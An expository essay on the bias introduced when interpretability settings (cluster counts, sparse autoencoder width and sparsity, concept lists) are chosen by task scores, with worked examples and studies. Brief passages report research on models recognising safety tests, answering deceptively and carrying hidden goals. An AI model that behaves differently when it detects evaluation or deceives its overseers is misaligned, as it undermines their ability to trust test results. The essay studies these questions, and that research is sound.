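# Choosing interpretability hyperparameters by task performance, and the bias this introduces

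## What has to be chosen, and which scores are used to choose it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Interpretability researchers look for shorter descriptions of those steps, often using concepts that people have words for, such as "black wings" or "water in the background". Before fitting a method that produces these descriptions, a researcher must choose its settings, called hyperparameters, such as how many concepts it should look for, how many of them may apply to one photograph, or which concepts go on a list.

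The network under study does not show which hyperparameter values are right, so many researchers try several and keep the one that scores best on a task, such as naming the species in a photograph. This is sensible in ordinary machine learning, where the aim is to do well on the task. The aim of an explanation is to describe correctly what a network computes, and it is not obvious that choosing values by task score serves that aim.

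### Three families of methods and one small classifier

Suppose the explained model, meaning the network we want to interpret, sorts photographs into crows, gulls and herons. It takes the pixel values of a photograph x as input, each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer produces a score for each species. The numbers computed inside the network for a given input are its activations. We can split the network at one layer into a first part h, which computes the activations a = h(x), and a second part g, which computes the scores from a. The whole network is then f(x) = g(h(x)).

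Now take n photographs, record d activations for each, and stack them as the rows of a table A. Many methods of concept discovery look for two smaller or simpler tables whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ ZD

Each of the k rows of D is a direction in activation space and a candidate concept. Each row of Z holds the codes for one photograph, which are the amounts of each concept in it. If the layer has three activations and a photograph produces (2, 1, 3), the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) rebuild these activations exactly with codes 2 and 1. If the first direction turns out to be associated with dark wings and the second with water, a researcher would read the photograph as a strongly dark-winged bird with some water around it.

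*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that concept extraction methods developed separately all minimise the squared difference between A and ZD, and differ only in the constraints they place on Z and D.

| Method | Codes Z | Directions D | Settings left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | A single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | Cluster centres | Number of clusters |
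| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative entries | No negative entries | Number of concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Output of a small encoder network, few non-zero entries per row | The decoder's weights | Dictionary width and sparsity |

With k-means, every photograph belongs to exactly one cluster, and the cluster's centre replaces the photograph's activations. ACE, an early method for discovering concepts automatically, does this with segments of images. The advantage is that the replacement always lies close to real activations, but Fel and colleagues point out that a single cluster cannot express a combination of concepts. If the two directions above were cluster centres, k-means would assign the dark-winged bird on water to the dark-wing cluster, and its description would omit the water.

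Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT and ICE use, combines concepts only by addition. A code can be any non-negative number, such as 2 or 0.3, so no concept can cancel another, and the concepts tend to be parts. The standard version of the method requires non-negative activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines the encoder as Z = σ(AW + b), where A holds the activations, W and b are learned, and σ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. Each unit is called a latent, and its direction is one row of the dictionary D. The number of latents is the dictionary width, and the average number active on one input is L0. The size of the layer can be a poor guide to both. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025)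 used 32,000 latents to describe layers of 768 activations in the image model DINOv2, with eight latents active for each image patch.

Some SAEs limit the number of active latents directly. Others add a penalty to the training objective. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of interpretability methods, writes this objective as the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute codes, where λ is a hyperparameter that balances the two terms. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The number of active latents can change the description even when the photograph and the classifier stay the same. For the earlier photograph with activations (2, 1, 3) and the same two directions, if two latents may be active, the best codes are 2 on the dark-wing direction and 1 on the water direction, so the description includes water. If only one may be active, the best code is 2.5 on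 the dark-wing direction, with a squared error of 1.5, and the description doesn't include water.

Concept bottleneck models belong to the third family. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first compute scores s = c(x) for a list of named concepts, then predict the answer r(s) from those scores alone. Their bird model scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used the scores to choose among 200 species. A person can inspect the scores, correct a wrong one and see the answer change.

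The main setting here is the concept set, the list of concepts the model may use. Koh and colleagues took theirs from existing annotations, which are expensive. Newer versions avoid that expense. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the list, a filter shortens it, and an image-text model supplies the concept labels for training. A researcher can then produce many candidate lists at little cost, and has to pick one.

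### Why the activations do not settle the choice

Choosing the number of clusters or concepts, k, by how closely ZD reconstructs A gives no stopping point. An extra direction can always go unused, so the smallest achievable error never rises as k grows, and with one cluster per photograph it falls to zero. Using fewer active concepts shortens the description but usually worsens the reconstruction. Plotting sparsity against reconstruction error gives a curve of acceptable compromises but does not show which one is correct.

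Two accounts of a layer can fit the data perfectly and still disagree about which concept is present. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which a layer shows only two patterns, u and v, each half the time. One account has two concepts, each with its own pattern. In the other, a common concept is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two cases out of three and v otherwise, while a rarer concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both accounts predict u and v in equal shares. But when v appears, the first account identifies the concept with certainty, while the second gives even odds between its two concepts.

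Reconstruction also treats every regularity in the activations alike, whether or not the rest of the network responds to it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that the concept "grass" may help to reconstruct the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard without affecting the network's decision that the dog is a St Bernard. Researchers therefore turn to scores that involve answers, but the vocabulary for these scores is a problem.

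### Three different things called performance

In this literature, "performance" refers to at least three measurements. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "downstream performance" for correct answers on the task. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as "approximation performance", meaning how closely the explanation matches the model it explains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports "causal editing performance", which concerns the effects of changing the activations. A reader told only that a setting "performed best" cannot tell which of these it maximised.

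Label accuracy compares an explanation with the correct answers in a dataset. To compute it, a researcher usually fits a small classifier that sees only the codes or concept scores and has to produce the label. Write e(x) for the answer obtained in this way and y for the correct one. Over n photographs,

label accuracy = (1/n) × the number of photographs with e(x) = y

Probe accuracy measures whether a small classifier can predict the right answer from the parts of the explanation. Sparse probing is a strict form of this test for SAEs, in which the classifier may use only a few latents, sometimes one, and the label is often a concept such as sentiment. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that this limit applies to probes in general, since later layers may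 never use a property that a probe can decode.

Output agreement replaces the correct answer with the explained model's own answer, right or wrong:

output agreement = (1/n) × the number of photographs with e(x) = f(x)

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) calls this formula surrogate fidelity. It measures how closely the explanation reproduces what the network does, including its mistakes. Suppose the bird classifier is right on 90 photographs out of 100. An explanation that copies its every answer has an output agreement of 100% and a label accuracy of 90%. An explanation with a label accuracy of 95% is better at naming birds, but it must differ from the network on at least five photographs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, makes the same distinction between alignment to a learned model and alignment to the signal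 in the data.

Two details affect how much an agreement figure is worth. If the classifier answers "gull" for 90 photographs in 100, an explanation consisting of the single word "gull" agrees with it 90% of the time. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore measures improvement over a stated reference. With M for the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities,

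skill = 1 − M(explanation, model) / M(reference, model)

A skill of one means exact agreement, zero means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse than the reference. The direction of the scale also varies between papers. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is an average loss, so a lower number is better.

Researchers also have to choose how to compute e(x). They can fit a new small classifier on the codes, this time to predict the network's answers, or they can put the rebuilt activations back into the network and run its second part on them, so that e(x) = g(zD). A new classifier may predict the network's answers from information in the codes that g would not have used. Reinsertion tests whether the reconstruction keeps the information g requires, but it doesn't test whether each direction in D has the role its name suggests.

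That calls for an intervention test. The researcher changes the part of the activations that the explanation names, runs the rest of the network, and checks the new answer against the one the explanation predicts. For m such changes, with a′ for the altered activations and p for the predicted answer,

intervention score = (1/m) × the number of changes with g(a′) = p

If the explanation of the bird classifier includes the claim that removing "dark wings" turns crows into gulls, the test removes that direction from photographs of crows and counts how many the classifier then labels as gulls. Fel, Boutin and colleagues use a graded version of this test. They set codes to zero one at a time, in order of claimed importance, and record how quickly the network's score for the class falls.

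A more demanding test swaps internal values between inputs. The researcher takes the value of a named part of the network from one photograph, inserts it while the network processes another, and makes the same swap in the explanation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps that have equivalent effects in the network and the explanation. With nothing swapped, the measure reduces to output agreement. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which the swaps detect an error that output agreement misses. A network with two true-or-false inputs and its proposed explanation both answer correctly on all four combinations, so label accuracy and output agreement are perfect. The explanation has two internal variables,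 and each allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs for swapping, 32 in total. The network and the explanation give different results on six of them, so the explanation is wrong about the network's internals and scores 81.25%.

An intervention test can show that the edited part influences the answer, but not what information that part carried. For this reason, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) recommends asking both what information is present and what information is used.

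*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places claims about a feature on a scale that helps distinguish the scores. Being able to decode a feature supports a claim near the bottom. Replacing activations with their reconstruction without changing the network's behaviour supports a higher claim, and changing behaviour by intervening on the feature supports one higher still. The top level is an account that predicts the outcome of changes it was not fitted to. The paper adds that the levels are not a chain of logical implications, so success on one does not replace a test of another.

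### Explaining a finished model and building a new one

Tuning a setting means different things depending on whether the model already exists. K-means, matrix factorisation and SAEs usually describe a model whose weights are frozen. Going from 10 clusters to 20 changes the description of the bird classifier but not the classifier itself, so the description can be right or wrong about the classifier. Label accuracy does not measure whether it is right, because the formula for label accuracy does not include the classifier f.

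A concept bottleneck model trained as one from the start is itself the model being explained. Adding "beak length" to the concept set produces a different classifier with different reasons for its answers. Choosing the list by label accuracy is then ordinary model selection, since there is no earlier network to misdescribe or to compare outputs with. The answer depends only on the concept scores, so editing a score changes the answer by construction. It remains unclear whether a score labelled "dark wings" tracks only dark wings or also carries other information about the species, a problem known as leakage. Koh and colleagues therefore measure concept accuracy as well as task accuracy. When they train both stages together, a weight λ sets the importance of the concepts relative to the answer, and they report the value with the highest task accuracy among those that keep concept accuracy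 high.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models fall between models built to be interpretable and explanations of existing models. In the set-up that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse, an existing network's feature extractor stays frozen, a new layer translates its activations into concept scores, and a new classifier predicts the answer from those scores. The result is a new model, so if someone presents it as an explanation of the original network, the new classifier has to agree with the old one, and label accuracy does not test that. An explanation of one model can also be used to build another. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract concepts from a trained network with SAEs, have a multimodal language model name them, and build a bottleneck model on the result. The SAE's width, chosen to describe the first model,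 then affects which concepts the second can use.

Researchers can choose settings without scoring them against labels. *BELLATREX* (2022), a method for explaining random forests (predictors that combine many decision trees), selects its settings by how closely the explanation's prediction matches the forest's, which requires no additional labelled data. The same search over settings can use any of the three scores, and different scores can lead to different choices. A researcher might cluster the bird classifier's activations into 5, 10 and 20 groups and keep the 20 groups because they best predict the species, though the classifier is the same in every run. Does an explanation chosen to maximise one of these scores describe the network's computation, the network's answers, or the photographs and their labels?

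## How choosing by a score can distort an explanation

Researchers trust task scores mainly because a task is a test that an explanation can fail. This is a good reason, but it holds only for questions that the task addresses.

### The case for judging by tasks

Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers cannot check the concepts they discover against a correct list. They can measure reconstruction error for any network, but adding concepts lowers it, and its size is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). New designs improved this trade-off, but the team could not say what a lower, still non-zero error implied about an SAE's usefulness, or how low the error had to go.

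Testing SAEs on tasks gave clearer results. The team had predicted that sparse probes on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use SAEs for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) also went poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent advantage for SAE probes across 113 datasets. The team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, a decision it doubts it could have made confidently without tasks. It still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal hidden in a model.

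A task is harder to game when methods are compared with strong baselines. Anthropic researchers subtracted a single direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to stop it from recognising safety tests as tests, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The DeepMind team reports that SAEs did not beat this simple method, a result that no reconstruction score could have revealed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) argues for tying research to objective tasks that connect to concrete safety goals.

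The team also acknowledges the danger of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark full of them but would miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could score well on the task without serving the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply to the team, supports the general approach but objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that task scores had stopped reflecting progress toward the goal.

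That objection matters a great deal for hyperparameters, because searching over settings is a form of optimisation. The DeepMind team also mostly asks whether a method is useful, which it can be without describing a network correctly. For example, a set of clusters may be excellent for finding gulls in photographs but misrepresent how a particular classifier finds them.

### A classifier with an unused cue

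Suppose a classifier separates crows from gulls. It answers "crow" whenever its activations register dark wings and "gull" otherwise. This cue, A, gives the right species for 80% of photographs. The activations also register water in the background. Reading water as "gull" and dry land as "crow" would give the right species for 90% of photographs, but the later layers make no use of this cue, B. Half of the photographs show crows, and within each species the errors of the two cues are independent. In 1,000 photographs we would expect these numbers:

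| | Water cue right | Water cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Wing cue right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Wing cue wrong** | 180 | 20 |

A researcher who does not know any of this groups the activations into two clusters with k-means. The result depends on how the activations are scaled. If the wing activation is −1 or +1 and the water activation is −s or +s, the best two clusters separate dark wings from light wings when s is below 1, and water from land when s is above 1. The researcher can change s by rescaling the activations before clustering, so this is a hyperparameter. They try both versions and compare the scores.

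| Clusters split on | Label accuracy | Output agreement | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wings (A) | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Water (B) | 90% | 74% | 0% |

Label accuracy favours the water clusters by ten points. Their output agreement is only 74%, because the two cues point to the same species only when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the explanation were right, switching the water activation would reverse the classifier's answer. It never does, so the intervention score is zero. A researcher who looks only at label accuracy will still report that the classifier recognises gulls by the water behind them. That is wrong about the classifier, although water is the better clue in the photographs themselves.

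Label accuracy stays at 90% with four clusters, one for each combination of cues. The best guess at the species still follows the water cue, because that cue is right in 180 of the 260 cases where the two cues conflict. A researcher who breaks ties in favour of the simpler explanation will therefore choose two clusters over four and leave out the wing cue.

A wider search makes this kind of mistake more likely. If each candidate setting has a 10% chance of isolating a cue that the network doesn't use but that predicts the label better than the network does, then with 20 independent settings the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Choosing by label accuracy will then select such a setting.

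### When the unused cue is nearly a copy

Output agreement exposes the error in this example because the cues disagree on a quarter of the photographs. If nearly all the dark-winged birds in the collection stood on dry land and nearly all the light-winged ones were near water, the cues could disagree on only 10 photographs in 1,000. The water clusters would then agree with the classifier 99% of the time, even though it still used only the wings.

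Real clusters put some examples in the wrong group, which can easily erase a one-point difference. If the wing clusters misplace 1% of photographs, the two explanations get the same score. A small test set may also contain no relevant evidence, since there is a 37% chance that the cues never disagree in a random sample of 100 photographs.

An intervention test can still separate the wing cue from the water cue. The answer changes when the researcher switches only the wing activation, but not when they switch only the water activation. The test works because it creates combinations of cues that are rare in the collection.

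Intervention tests can also miss a cue that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical inference in the field, warns that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. If our classifier answered "crow" whenever either cue pointed to a crow, then the answer would stay the same when we removed dark wings from a crow on dry land, and the researcher might conclude that wings play no part. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for such cases, which here would mean changing the cues together as well as one at a time.

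### A wrong target and a lucky draw

Choosing the highest score causes a separate problem when the scores are noisy. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true label accuracy of 0.80, and measures each on about 1,600 photographs, which gives a standard error of 0.01. Some settings will score a little above 0.80 by luck and others a little below. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

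0.80 + 1.87 × 0.01 ≈ 0.819

With 100 settings, the expected highest score is about 0.825. When the researcher scores every setting on the same photographs, the errors tend to be correlated, so the highest score exceeds the true score by less on average.

It helps to write the measured score as a sum. Let faithfulness be whichever quantity the researcher actually cares about, such as output agreement or the intervention score. Then

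measured label accuracy = faithfulness + (true label accuracy − faithfulness) + noise

If faithfulness means output agreement, the water clusters have a true label accuracy of 0.90 = 0.74 + 0.16, and the wing clusters have 0.80 = 1.00 − 0.20. The noise is different on new photographs, so a setting that scored highest only by luck falls back to 0.80 on average. New photographs don't change the term in brackets, which is the wrong-target bias. The water clusters will therefore score about 90% again, and the researcher may take this as confirmation.

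Collecting more data makes the wrong choice more likely. The water clusters outscore the wing clusters about 97 times in 100 with 100 test photographs, and almost always with 1,600.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. It gives the example of a researcher who treats the fact that a concept is decodable as evidence that the network computes it. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error. For much of the mismatch, the paper recommends comparing results with those from deliberately chosen alternatives, such as a network with random weights.

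### Circular analysis in neuroscience

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. By then, neuroscientists were already arguing about a related error that more closely resembles choosing hyperparameters by task performance.

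In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) described how using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it can distort the results. They found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of the 134 brain-imaging papers they examined, which five leading journals had published in 2008. Another 20 papers gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the affected analysis and the distortion may be small.

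The distortion can also be very large. The researchers demonstrated this with scans of volunteers who had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select the points in one brain region that responded differently between conditions. They divided the scans only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the type of judgement more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same analysis.

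The researchers had split the data into training and test sets only after the test runs had influenced the selection. When they made the selection with independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the type of judgement. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still clearly better than chance.

An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by choosing the number of clusters on all the photographs and splitting them only for the final probe. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend using separate data for selection, or cross-validation with the selection repeated from scratch for every split. Either method would remove the noise from the earlier example of 20 equal settings, but would not change the choice between water and wings. Even the 75% that remained in the brain scans shows only that the activity patterns carry information about the object,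 not whether the rest of the brain uses it.

In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that circular analyses, which presented existing knowledge as a new discovery, affected more than three thousand studies over a decade. Rubinov proposes a different remedy for this problem, which is to test a supposed discovery against a benchmark model that already includes what is known. In the bird example, a researcher could similarly test whether the water clusters explain anything about the classifier's answers beyond what the correct labels predict. They do not, because within each species the classifier's answers are independent of the water.

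### Information that a network holds but does not use

The unused cue is a realistic example only if training can leave a network with information it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer.

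They froze the trained networks and fitted probes to decode tense from the activations, using other sentences that varied in tense. For one network to which tense was useless, the probe reached 81.0% accuracy. It reached 81.1% for a network of the same type to which tense might have mattered, because that network had trained on an equally large set of mixed sentences. Guessing would have given 50%. The probe's accuracy therefore did not distinguish the two networks.

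Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input words, which the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. When they started from random embeddings instead and used the full dataset, probe accuracy for the same type of network fell from 78.3% to 62.9%, which is still above chance. In a synthetic task, networks encoded a property that the researchers had added to the data as random noise. A network can therefore hold information because its input contained it, or because an earlier stage of training left it there.

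A probe can also succeed by detecting a property that correlates with the one being studied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may partly be detecting how common the words are. A setting chosen for its probe accuracy may then have scored higher because of the correlated property.

Ravichander and colleagues studied small networks of an older kind. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and used a linear probe to read truth from its activations. They also used an SAE to divide the activations into 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice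 between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

They then removed latents and checked whether the model's answers changed. Removing latents on both lists reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. However, removing the probe-only latents had the larger effect on the probe's reading. A researcher who chose latents by their importance to the probe would mostly have chosen ones with little influence on the model's answers.

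The contrast is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the latents on both lists were chosen partly for their estimated effect on the output and so were likely to do better. When the researchers ranked the latents using half of the statements and measured the effects on the other half, the figures were 12% for latents on both lists and 8.5% for probe-only latents. Taking into account each latent's activity, as well as its alignment with the probe, also nearly tripled the share of reversed answers, from 6.1% to 17.6%. Decodability therefore seems to be a poor but somewhat informative guide to what this model uses.

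How poor a guide accuracy is to causal effect may depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured how accurately a linear method recovers the relation between a concept and its parent in a hierarchy, and how strongly the directions it finds control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy and little causal effect. A researcher who had seen the two measures agree on Llama and then chosen settings for Qwen by accuracy alone would have had false confidence in the result.

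### Equal accuracy, different genes

When many settings score almost the same, noise can determine which one is picked. This may not reduce accuracy, but it can change the explanation. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) measured how much explanations can differ in cancer genetics, where researchers often treat a classifier's most influential inputs as a biological finding.

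Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. A logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each model used one of 100 random splits of the patients into training and test groups, and one of 100 values of C, a hyperparameter that controls how strongly training penalises large weights. A low C means a strong penalty. The average accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points.

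The most important genes differed far more between strongly and weakly penalised models. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models, and in none for weakly penalised ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly penalised models and in 87 for weakly penalised ones.

Researchers in this area often fit models over a range of settings and average the explanations. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers doing this, each with ten values of C and ten divisions of the patients, and found the individual model whose top genes best matched each averaged list. The C of that model had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the centre of the researcher's range. Moving the centre from 0.01 to 10 changed mean accuracy by 0.06 points, but after Bensmail excluded the genes that both kinds of model shared, shortlists of ten genes from the two ranges had only 2.4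 genes in common on average.

This study varies the settings of the explained model, not those of the explainer. Each value of C produces a different classifier, and each gene list may accurately describe its own classifier. The study is therefore not direct evidence that tuning an SAE or a clustering method produces a wrong description of a fixed network. A direct test would keep one classifier, vary only the explainer's settings, and compare the concepts found under settings with nearly equal scores.

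The study shows that a task score can do little to constrain an explanation, and that even a tiny difference in score can consistently favour one explanation over another. Strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions, so choosing by accuracy would keep favouring the same genes, for a gain of a fifth of a percentage point.

### When choosing by task does no harm

Wrong-target bias can occur only when the score ranks settings differently from the property the researcher wants to describe. In several common situations, the two rankings agree or their differences do not matter.

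If the explained model is almost always right, label accuracy closely approximates output agreement. The two scores can differ only on inputs where the model is wrong, so with an error rate of ε they differ by at most ε. A setting that leads another by more than 2ε in label accuracy must therefore also lead it in output agreement. For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of more than two points is enough. For the crow and gull classifier, which is wrong 20% of the time, the lead would have to exceed 40 points, but the water clusters led by ten. This guarantee covers only the model's answers, so a cue the model doesn't use can still score highest if it nearly duplicates the one it does use.

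The task may also depend on the model being explained. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. A setting that helps them succeed has helped them learn something about the model. The same holds for predicting how the model will respond to an intervention, as long as the researcher tests the predictions on cases not used to choose the setting.

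Choosing by task performance is harmless when nobody needs a description of the mechanism. A company that wants to detect harmful requests from a model's activations needs only an accurate detector, so it can choose the dictionary width that gives the best detection on fresh data. This choice misleads only if someone later presents the selected latents as the reason for the model's behaviour. Apart from the problem of leakage, choosing by label accuracy is also harmless for a concept bottleneck model trained from scratch.

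Researchers can also safely use a task score to choose between settings that did equally well on an adequate intervention test, since the winner is no less faithful than the others by that measure. If all the high-scoring settings produce the same concepts, it hardly matters which one the researcher keeps. The gene study shows why researchers should compare the concepts before assuming they are the same.

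## Setting the width and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE requires choosing how many latents it has (its width) and how many of them can be active at once (its L0). The wrong width usually gives a description that is too coarse or too fine for its purpose, but the wrong L0 can do more damage, because latents that would have matched single concepts become mixtures of several. Researchers have used task scores to set both, and the case for doing so is stronger for L0.

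### Width and feature splitting

An early SAE study at Anthropic found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A wider SAE had three latents instead, one for letters in base64, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a narrow SAE is replaced by several more specific ones in a wider SAE.

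Some researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would converge on the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They then took single latents from a wider SAE, added them to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rose, the combined SAE was representing the same information twice. The latents that helped were mostly those pointing in a new direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrower SAE. (Cosine similarity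 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The narrower SAE's error was 2.70 where that latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The wider SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Narrow SAEs therefore miss some features altogether and describe others coarsely.

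A wide SAE can also learn latents for combinations of features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents can describe every coloured shape by activating two at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours this second solution because only one latent has to be active.

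Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller SAE on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete. Its units closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which suggests that many latents in wide SAEs are combinations of latents from narrower ones.

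General measures of quality don't indicate where to stop either. In the following figures from Leask and colleagues, the last column gives the share of the damage from deleting GPT-2's activations that is avoided by replacing them with the reconstruction instead.

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
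| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Both measures keep improving, but by less and less. The researchers conclude that the choice of width is subjective and advise trying several to see which best suits the task. They studied only two language models, and they say their methods do not show which width suits which task.

### Why splitting has no natural end

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) explains mathematically why wider SAEs keep splitting features. It analyses an ideal SAE that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the codes, where every latent direction has length one and codes cannot be negative.

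Suppose a photograph produces activations (3, 4), and two latents point along the two axes. They reconstruct the activations with codes 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A new latent pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs them just as well with a single code of 5, so the penalty is smaller. A new latent can reduce the penalty in the same way whenever two latents with different directions are both active on one input. If nothing limits the number of latents, the solution with the smallest penalty gives every data point its own latent.

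Fewer latents are enough when several data points lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias, a constant that it adds to every reconstruction. Points very close to the bias need no latent, because the penalty for using one would exceed the reduction in reconstruction error. Under the exact stopping condition that Dorrell derives, another latent cannot help once every reconstruction is within λ of its data point, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Splitting can therefore end, but when it ends depends on the penalty and the spread of the data, not on how many concepts the network uses.

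The result is most general in what Dorrell calls the wide convex limit. With N data points and at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, the training problem has an equivalent convex form, in which every local optimum is also a global one. Extreme splitting in this limit is therefore a result of the objective rather than of poor training. But the limit requires 500,500 latents for just 1,000 data points, and real SAEs train on hundreds of millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The result shows that the objective favors splitting, but it doesn't predict how much splitting occurs at a width of 16,000.

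Dorrell also shows that this ideal SAE cannot have separate latents for a general concept and a special case of it, each active whenever its concept is present. Because "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the optimum either replaces "dog" with a latent for each kind of dog or has a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors (feature absorption). The lack of a general "dog" latent in a wide SAE therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a general concept of a dog.

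The theory leaves out the encoders of real SAEs, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Dorrell checked these conditions on an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations for web text. Among 3,700 latents, no pair violated the conditions on that kind of text, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. An SAE that suits one kind of text may fit another badly, so a width chosen on English prose may not be right for code.

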